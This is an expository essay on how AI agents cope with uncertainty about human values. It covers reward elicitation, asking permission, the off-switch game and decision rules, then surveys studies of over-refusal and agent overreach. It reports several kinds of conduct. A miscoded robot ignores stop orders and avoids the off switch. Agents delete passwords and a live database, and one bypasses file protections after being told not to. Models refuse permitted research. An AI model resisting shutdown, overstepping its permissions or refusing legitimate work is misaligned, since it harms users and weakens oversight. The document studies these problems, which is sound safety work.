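Suppose the machine in the garage can phone the family and ask whether the boxes hold keepsakes. Stop has a value of 0 either way. Careful has a value of 6 if the boxes hold junk (R1) and −1 if they hold keepsakes (R2), and Bold has values of 10 and −8. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, the best choice without a call is Careful, with an expected value of 2.5. After a truthful answer, the machine would choose Bold under R1 and Stop under R2, which raises the expected value to 5. The answer therefore adds 2.5, and the machine should call if making the call subtracts less than that.

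For a question that settles which reward function is true, the value is

E[max over a of V_R(a)] − max over a of E[V_R(a)],

where both averages are over R. If the machine is already 99% sure that the boxes hold junk, the call is worth only 0.08, because it would almost certainly choose Bold anyway. The call is worth most when the probability of junk is 7/11, where its value is 32/11, or about 2.9. This is also the largest expected regret of the best mixture of Careful and Bold, since an answer is worth exactly the regret it removes.

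A machine that minimizes its largest regret doesn't need probabilities. Careful has a largest regret of 4, while calling and then acting on the answer has a regret equal to the cost of the call under both reward functions. The machine should call if that cost is below 4, or below 2.9 if it can randomize. A maximin agent won't pay even a cent to call, because stopping without a call guarantees zero. If it calls and learns that the boxes hold keepsakes, it stops anyway and has paid for the call, so its worst payoff is slightly below zero. The unanimity rule with Stop as the default has the same defect. This seems to me a strong reason not to use either rule, in this form, for an agent that can ask.

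The call is worth less if the family may answer wrongly. If they are mistaken one time in ten, the expected value after the call falls from 5 to 4.1. If they are mistaken more than 4/11 of the time (about 36%), the machine would choose Careful whatever they said, so the call would be worthless.

### Letting regret pick the next question

A task may have hundreds of unknown rewards, and the answers to most questions about them would change nothing. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses the agent's current plan to find the questions that matter. It asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?" People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but a bound query can be rephrased as a choice. If the worst outcome counts as 0 and the best as 10, asking whether a clean kitchen is worth at least 6 is equivalent to asking whether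 someone would take a clean kitchen for certain over a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Each answer raises the lower bound on that reward or reduces its upper bound.

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find the minimax-regret policy, along with the adversary's reply to it (a reward function and the best policy for that function).
2. For each state and action, multiply the gap between the reward's bounds by how often the agent's policy takes that action there. Do the same for the adversary's policy, and keep the larger product.
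3. Ask about the pair with the largest product, with b halfway between its bounds.
4. Stop when the maximum regret is small enough.

Suppose the reward for dusting the attic is uncertain by 10 points, but neither policy dusts it more than 0.1 times on average. The reward for mopping the hall is uncertain by only 4 points, but one policy mops it three times. Multiplying the uncertainty by the number of times gives at most 1 for the attic and 12 for the hall, so the agent asks about the hall.

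On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found near-optimal policies in fewer than 50 questions on average. It took up to 100 to bring the maximum regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal whatever the remaining rewards are. The method left the intervals at 67.8% of their original total width. Another method, which always halved the widest interval, reduced the total to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly because it asked about rewards that didn't affect the decision.

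In a larger problem with 900 state-action pairs, a system had to divide computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after about 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When Regan and Boutilier used the maximin policy to choose the questions instead, the questions covered 68% of the pairs and more regret remained.

The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. Each answer permanently removes part of the set, so one wrong answer can exclude the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. Giving even a hundred correct answers would also be a lot of work for a household.

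### Asking permission to change things

Some questions can be much simpler. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider an agent that knows its goal but not which features of a house it may change along the way. The agent treats each feature it is unsure about as locked until the user gives permission to change it, so its default is the best policy that changes none of these features, if one exists.

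In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require moving one of two boxes or opening a door. The house also contains a third box and a second door that no sensible route would disturb. They call a feature relevant if the best policy would change it under some combination of permissions. The robot finds the relevant features by planning with different sets of features locked, and it can ignore the third box and the second door.

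Users have limited patience, so the robot may ask only once, about at most *k* features. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret now means how much worse the result is than if it had asked a different question. Suppose the safe route takes 12 minutes, crossing the carpet takes 4, and moving a box takes 7, and the robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only moving the box is allowed, and it loses 5 minutes compared with asking about the box. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that only crossing the carpet is allowed, and it loses 8 minutes, so it should ask about the carpet.

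Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found the best question by this measure, and it was much faster than an exhaustive search. A greedy method did about as well when *k* was small but fell behind as *k* grew. The gap was largest when the robot could ask about four of the ten relevant features.

If the list of features is complete and the user's permissions are correct, a poorly chosen question can't make this robot unsafe, because its safety depends on which features it leaves alone. At worst, the question is wasted and the robot takes a slow route. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers the case where the robot starts without a policy it knows is safe. Its algorithm is designed to ask about as few features as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves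 that none exists.

### Questions about second-best options

Under inverse reward design, a written reward gives little evidence of how the designer ranks behaviors other than the one it produced in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for an agent that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the function until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight. She never notices that she left out overnight flights, and the next time, the agent buys one.

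The method offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which is best. In one question, the functions ignore the nonstop flight's advantage, so one would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she picks the function that buys the daytime one, and the agent learns that she dislikes flying overnight. With ten candidate functions, naming a favorite has ten possible results, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 3,628,800 rankings.

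The agent asks the question it expects to give the most information, as in the later work on choosing test environments. It can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set the remaining one or two. Mindermann and colleagues tested these questions on simulated flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After about five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Large sets did better at first, because the agent still needed to find out what good behavior looks like.

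One test shows how questions can make an agent confidently wrong. The true reward included interactions between features, but the agent assumed a simple weighted sum. The answers made the agent nearly certain of its conclusions, yet its regret stayed high. When the agent allowed for interactions, the same simple questions worked well. The method also can't find the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so it would not have helped with lava.

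*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about whatever its teacher neglected. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. An ordinary learner treats the forgotten distance as deliberate and uses its first few questions to correct that mistake. Merker and colleagues first sort the features into three groups. The robot keeps what it learned about features the person taught well, replaces its estimates for neglected features with a flat prior, and assumes a weight near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. The most informative questions are then comparisons between movements that differ in the neglected features.

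In two simulated tasks, the robot's learned reward scored 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the teacher had neglected two features. Merker and colleagues also had 12 people answer questions, with and without a note naming the feature the robot was unsure about. The new prior and the notes each improved the learned reward, and worked best together. The notes also reduced the participants' workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so this study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself.

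Focusing attention also has a drawback. When simulated people attended only to the neglected feature, their answers contained no information about how to trade it off against other features, and in some tests the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the rest.

### Leaving the off switch alone

A robot can also learn what a person wants from whether they switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has a plan worth an unknown amount U to a person. It can carry out the plan without consulting the person, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

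A person who knows U and never errs lets the plan go ahead only if U is positive. Waiting therefore pays the larger of U and 0, and its advantage over the robot's best alternative is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting can't be negative. If the plan is Bold and the odds are even, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 5, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. The robot doesn't need to know the odds, because waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative under every reward function. Any decision rule that satisfies dominance therefore permits waiting, whatever the scale of the rewards.

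Waiting is no longer always the best choice if the person can err. At even odds, if the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 5 − 9*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 44%. If the robot is 99% sure that the boxes hold junk, it will wait only if *e* is below 0.8%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the right action is clear and a toddler with an off switch would only make things worse.

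They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is

σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely the decision follows U. Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a correction based on the plan's merits, and the second is what the robot would lose if corrections were as random as lightning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with a fallible person, the robot must be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone.

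In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good plan, especially when it had many to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. The game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

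### An order the agent can explain away

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the person knows. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal chance and only the person knows which. If θ is 1, the risky action loses 50. In 10% of robots, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ.

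A faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice, and it ignores an order to stop. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so people lose on average whatever they tell the robot. As with the empty dairy shelf, the truth is outside the agent's set, and here that leads the robot to treat a correct order as a human mistake.

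If the robot must obey an order to switch off, people can get an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and switching off any robot that doesn't take it. But a faulty robot that can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work will take that route. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even working robots switch themselves off. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, so even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch makes this approach fail.

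Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that it works even when the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot must also have no reason to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### Answers are behavior too

A truthful person who wants R and a contrary person who wants −R give the same answers, so no number of questions can rule out the reversed planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The agent still needs an assumption about how people answer. For a question such as "Do the boxes hold keepsakes?", the assumption that people mostly tell the truth is easier to defend than a theory of how their values shaped a year of shopping. That assumption becomes harder to defend as the questions get harder.

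As with the panel of judges, asking several relatives helps only with errors they don't share. If the whole family has forgotten that the wedding photographs are in the boxes, everyone will give the same wrong answer.

People may also be unable to judge what the agent asks about. Mindermann and colleagues note that it can be hard to choose between two reward functions that lead to very different kinds of bad behavior. Bound queries mention a number, b, which could shift people's answers, much as people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay.

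Questions also take up people's attention. If phoning the family lowers the payoff by 0.5 on the scale used for the garage, a machine that maximizes expected value will call only when it puts the probability that the contents are junk between 5% and about 94%. At 95%, it empties the garage without asking. If that 95% is accurate, it destroys keepsakes in one such garage out of twenty. If the 95% was a designer's guess, nobody knows how often it destroys keepsakes, and the machine never makes the call that would correct the guess.

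### Do language-model agents ask?

An agent must notice that an instruction is ambiguous before it can ask a question to clarify it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The request was ambiguous in 45 of the tasks. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice had sent two messages with that subject. The system instructions told the models to ask a short question instead of guessing, but they acted without asking first in 38.8% of these runs. The rate ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Human reviewers checked 13 of the ambiguous tasks and agreed that ten needed a question, so some of the guesses may have been reasonable.

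The models did much worse when the ambiguous item belonged to something larger, such as an email thread or a series of meetings. They acted without asking in 76.1% of those runs, compared with 10.6% of runs where the item stood alone.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred different parts of 48 computer tasks and ran five models on them in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools). The agents asked for clarification in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses, and 26.6% in the fourth. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, so developers may be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining the model.

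Agents' success depended heavily on what the instructions left out. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents asked would have raised this to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke a constraint every time. Full answers would have raised their success rate only from zero to 3.2%, because they seldom asked questions. A missing goal interrupts the work, but an agent can finish a task without suspecting that it broke a rule.

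Developers can require agents to confirm before acting. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a confirmation policy reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but lowered the share of tasks they completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Requiring a structured preview of each change lowered task completion less, but clearly reduced unauthorized changes in only one of the three models.

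## How much usefulness caution costs

Many users would accept a few unfinished tasks if the agent confirmed before acting. A more serious objection to robust methods is that an agent that respects every reward function it hasn't ruled out will end up doing nothing useful, however much evidence it collects. Econometricians have proved a similar result for maximin and found different problems with the other rules.

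### A trial in one town

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a policy maker who must choose between a new policy and the status quo. Suppose a manufacturer has tested a new setting for its household machines in Ashford and must decide what share of households in Burley should get it. The estimated benefit in Ashford, Y, is normally distributed around the true benefit, with a standard error of 1 point of satisfaction. The benefit in Burley may differ from Ashford's by up to 3 points in either direction. If the true benefit in Ashford is zero, Burley's could be anything from −3 to 3, and a larger trial in Ashford would not narrow that range. An agent that is unsure about human values faces the same problem if it doesn't know how much better acting is than its default.

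Their first theorem is that no decision rule dominates any other. Even a rule that ships the setting only when the trial goes badly is undominated. When Ashford's true benefit is zero, Burley's could be positive or negative. If two rules ship to different shares of Burley households on average, the one that ships to more does worse when Burley's benefit is negative, and the other does worse when it is positive. So one rule can dominate another only if both ship to the same share on average at every Ashford benefit for which Burley's could have either sign. With normal errors, two rules that agree on average over a range of true benefits must be the same rule. If the two towns were known to respond identically, any rule other than "ship if the estimate is above some cutoff" would be dominated.

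The theorem covers choices between two options. When there is a middle option, dominance can still rule some choices out, as in the garage, where Careful dominated a coin toss between Stop and Bold.

The second theorem shows that if the status quo is worth 0 whatever the facts, never shipping is a maximin choice, whatever the trial finds. Never shipping guarantees 0, while any rule that sometimes ships has a negative expected value for some possible value of the benefit, because normally distributed errors can produce an encouraging estimate even when the setting does harm. More generally, the result requires that the status quo might be the better option, and that its worst outcome across all cases be no worse than its worst outcome across the cases where it is better. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically a maximin rule,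 so maximin gives no guidance.

Minimax regret does use the trial. Let *k* be the largest possible difference between the towns (here 3) and σ the standard error. If *k* is below about 1.25σ, the only minimax-regret rule is to ship to everyone when the estimate is positive and to no one when it is negative. Above that threshold, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules. Two of them are:

- **Smooth rule:** ship to a share Φ(Y / √(2*k*²/π − σ²)) of households, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.
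- **Straight-line rule:** raise the share steadily from 0 at Y = −ρ to 1 at Y = ρ, where ρ = *k*(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)). In this example, ρ is about 2.99.

For an estimate of 3, the straight-line rule means shipping to everyone, and the smooth rule means shipping to 92% of households. Both rules have a largest expected regret of 1.5, as does any mixture of the two. Shipping to everyone whenever the estimate is positive has a largest regret of about 1.74. The 1.5 is half of *k*, much like the bound for an agent that can't tell R from −R. A trial a hundred times larger would not reduce this regret.

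The proof assumes that the set of possibilities is convex and symmetric around zero, and that benefits depend linearly on which possibility is true. Under these conditions, a minimax-regret rule must sometimes split the households if it uses the same summary of the data and ships more as the evidence improves.

Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among the tied rules. One is profiled regret, which is the largest regret at each possible value of something the data do identify, such as Ashford's true benefit:

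| True benefit in Ashford | Coin toss | Smooth rule | Straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The straight-line rule does at least as well as the smooth one everywhere in this example, although for other values of *k* and σ the smooth rule can be slightly better near zero. The other suggestion is to pick the rule that randomizes least often. Among symmetric rules of this general shape, that is again the straight-line rule, which splits households only when the estimate is within 2.99 points of zero, while the smooth rule always splits them. Randomizing less is especially important for a single machine, because it can't spread its losses over many households.

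Maximin leads to paralysis, but a system that uses minimax regret acts fully once the evidence is strong enough. The weakness of minimax regret is that it may leave the designers to choose among several rules on other grounds.

### Every new hypothesis can veto a plan

Paralysis gets worse as an agent considers more reward functions. Adding one can lower a policy's worst payoff but never raise it, so the best payoff that maximin can guarantee never rises. If the designers measure payoffs from the default, the default scores zero under every reward function they add, while the worst payoff of any other policy can fall.

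If a machine has 1,000 plans that would each improve on its default, and every added reward function has an independent 1% chance of rating any given plan below the default, about 366 plans remain after 100 additions. About 7 remain after 500, and probably none after 1,000. Real hypotheses overlap, so the decline would be slower, but the number of acceptable plans never rises. Designers add hypotheses to make sure that the true reward function is in the set, but doing so can leave the machine with fewer useful plans.

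Doing nothing can also be the most harmful choice. A machine watching over a diabetic patient at night might find that the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low when nobody is awake to ask. An injection would save the patient, but the machine doesn't know whether the patient has refused such treatment.

| Action | Patient wants treatment | Patient has refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 |
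| Inject | 0 | −20 |

With these payoffs, maximin favors injecting, because −20 is better than −100. If payoffs are instead measured relative to doing nothing, then doing nothing scores 0 in both cases and injecting scores 100 or −20. Maximin now favors doing nothing, and the patient dies. This reference point protected the robot in Lavaland from arbitrary constants, but here it hides the harm of inaction. Minimax regret favors injecting with either set of payoffs, because the maximum regret is 20 for injecting and 100 for doing nothing.

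The example in the table doesn't meet the condition in Montiel Olea and colleagues' maximin theorem, because the worst result of doing nothing occurs when treatment would have been better. The theorem does apply if results are measured from the default.

Tests of robust planning also suggest that maximin is too cautious. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier work in which worst-case planning did poorly in most of the possible scenarios. They compared planners on simulated patients, a rescue robot avoiding swamps, and an underwater glider in the currents of the Norwegian Sea. In the rescue and glider tests, their regret-based planner generally had a lower maximum regret than a standard worst-case planner, partly because regret was the score. The uncertainty in these tests was about costs and the effects of actions, not about what anyone valued.

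### When an incomplete objective does unlimited damage

The case for caution depends on how badly an agent can perform without it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy reward leaves out some of the things people value. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between attributes.

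Suppose the household machine divides ten hours a week between cleaning and keeping its elderly owner company. The owner's utility is the natural logarithm of the cleaning hours plus the natural logarithm of the company hours. The proxy counts only cleaning.

| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
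| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

As the machine approaches ten hours of cleaning, the proxy gains less than 0.7 in total, while true utility falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy eventually causes arbitrarily large losses if two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is necessary as well as sufficient for such a guarantee. Diminishing returns usually satisfy it. If the owner instead valued every hour of cleaning and company equally, shifting hours between them would do no harm.

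The damage is often limited and comes only after an initial gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100, and true utility is the sum of the values. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16, and the recommender then maximizes revenue plus quality. If it trades the attributes off evenly, utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. A cautious designer would let this system run for a while and then stop it.

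A proxy can also go badly wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate state. The proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward for being in that state. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but is followed by about 1,000 steps without reward, so pursuing it averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 per step in the intermediate state, the agent stays there forever.

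How much caution such risks justify depends on how lopsided the losses are. If following the proxy gains *g* when the proxy is complete and loses *L* when it isn't, the default has the higher expected value once the probability of an omission exceeds

*g* / (*g* + *L*).

Suppose the household machine splits its hours evenly between cleaning and company by default. Moving to nine hours of cleaning gains 0.59 if only cleaning matters and loses 1.02 if company matters too, so the default is better if the chance that company matters is above 37%. At 9.999 hours the threshold drops to 8%, so less doubt is enough to justify holding back when the machine optimizes harder.

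The same model also produces paralysis. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the maximin solution is to switch it off immediately, for a gain of zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". To improve on it, they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires. People can then include in the proxy the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources they require, and revise it regularly.

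With two hours of cleaning and eight of company, for example, the owner would gain more from an extra hour of cleaning than from one of company. A machine that optimizes a proxy for cleaning alone raises true utility from 2.77 to 3.22 if the owner steps in when the hours are equal. The machine must therefore change things slowly enough for the owner to react. If it instead kept every attribute missing from the proxy fixed, it could never take an hour from company, and the hours would stay at two and eight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this restriction with regular changes of proxy leads to the best feasible state, if utility and the resource constraint have suitable shapes.

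### Measured refusals and oversteps

Experiments on reward learning don't show that caution reduces usefulness by a consistent amount. Caution sent one robot on a long detour around mud but made a trash robot more useful. These experiments were small simulations in which the researchers already knew the true reward.

More data exist on deployed language models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran ten public collections of prompts on six models and found little room left to improve on older tests of over-refusal, which use harmless requests that look dangerous. In specialized work, however, refusal rates still vary widely between models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, in matched sets of three that varied the biological risk of the target, and refusal rates ranged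 from below 1% to about 95%. Refusals are especially damaging in automated research because a single one can end the whole process. If a model refuses 5% of steps independently, a ten-step project finishes only about 60% of the time.

Refusing more often did not make a model better at spotting risk. Weidener and colleagues subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting risky requests.

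Agents that use tools often act with too little caution. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of model and software on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how clear the instructions were. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When the instructions named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the descriptions were vaguest.

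The potential damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or live system. Any rule that weighs stakes would treat those cases differently. The models were fairly small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer or larger models may do better.

How often agents overstep also depends on how much the user spells out. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder that held some trash and the only copy of a set of passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to change, but did so in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. Software that asks before continuing had overstepping rates of 0.2% to 4.5%,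 and more permissive software had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%. These figures don't include the time users spent answering the software's questions.

In ordinary use, serious overreach seems to be less common. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) extended 100 real coding sessions with situations that might lead an agent to overstep. On a scale from 1 (least overreach) to 10 (most), three recent models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations scored 1. But one of the models, Kimi K3, kept bypassing file protections after a written instruction not to, while the other two stopped.

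None of these studies measured how much usefulness is lost when an agent is cautious about values. The agents had no set of candidate reward functions to plan against. A refusal may come from a company's policy, and Weidener and colleagues found that safety policy was the stated reason for 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models. Most of the oversteps involved missing facts about targets or permissions. The results show that models can be too cautious with some requests and too bold with others, so making them more cautious with every request would fix the second problem but worsen the first.

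### Limited tasks, ambitious goals and competition

Robustness is easiest to defend for limited tasks. The robot sent to turn off a switch had a safe route and someone to ask, and the milk buyer could use prices as a common unit. In such cases the agent can act well without learning much about anyone's values.

But a task that sounds limited may have wide effects. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the necessary scope in at most 38% of runs when the task changed one self-contained object, compared with 60% and 77% for two kinds of task that used shared systems. For example, restarting one service is a small request, but the command may affect every customer. Designers must therefore limit what an agent can access as well as what they ask it to do.

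The goal of ambitious value learning is an account of human values good enough for an agent to optimize in unfamiliar situations. The main reason to doubt that robustness can support this is Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a reward function R and its negative, −R, can fit the same human behavior equally well. An agent asked to redesign a health system also can't fall back on a default known to be good, or compare everything at stake in money.

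With Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive method, people may be able to reach an ambitious goal through a series of limited ones. The owner only has to recognize which attributes matter most at the moment, not write down a complete utility function. This seems to me the most promising way to limit the usefulness lost to caution, but it requires people who can see what is happening and judge it correctly at every step. That is hard when an agent works faster than they do or when the harm appears years later.

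Bayesians would replace worst-case rules with maximizing expected value under a good prior. Hadfield-Menell's remark that a prior can give disasters more weight than windfalls supports this view. In the medical example, the machine would inject if it gave the patient's consent a probability above one sixth, and it would not refuse because of a far-fetched hypothesis. However, when the evidence can't change the odds, nothing corrects a bad prior. Checking for dominance doesn't help either, because Montiel Olea and colleagues' first theorem implies that a rule based on a bad prior is as undominated as any other. When the designers can defend only a range of probabilities, using that range is more honest than choosing a single prior.

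A developer that accepts limits on optimization may also lose customers to one that doesn't, if those limits reduce performance as much as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicted. Weidener and colleagues report that AI companies already compete on how seldom their models refuse harmless requests. Ji and colleagues point to a similar pressure to reduce confirmation prompts. Anthropic says that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts, and it gave users' fatigue with them as a reason for introducing a mode with fewer prompts.

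Recklessness also does harm. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent that was supposed to work on a test system deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental businesses rely on. Competition could therefore reward agents that ask only when the answer matters. But customers notice every unnecessary question and rarely learn when a question prevented a deletion, so the market may still favor agents that ask too little.
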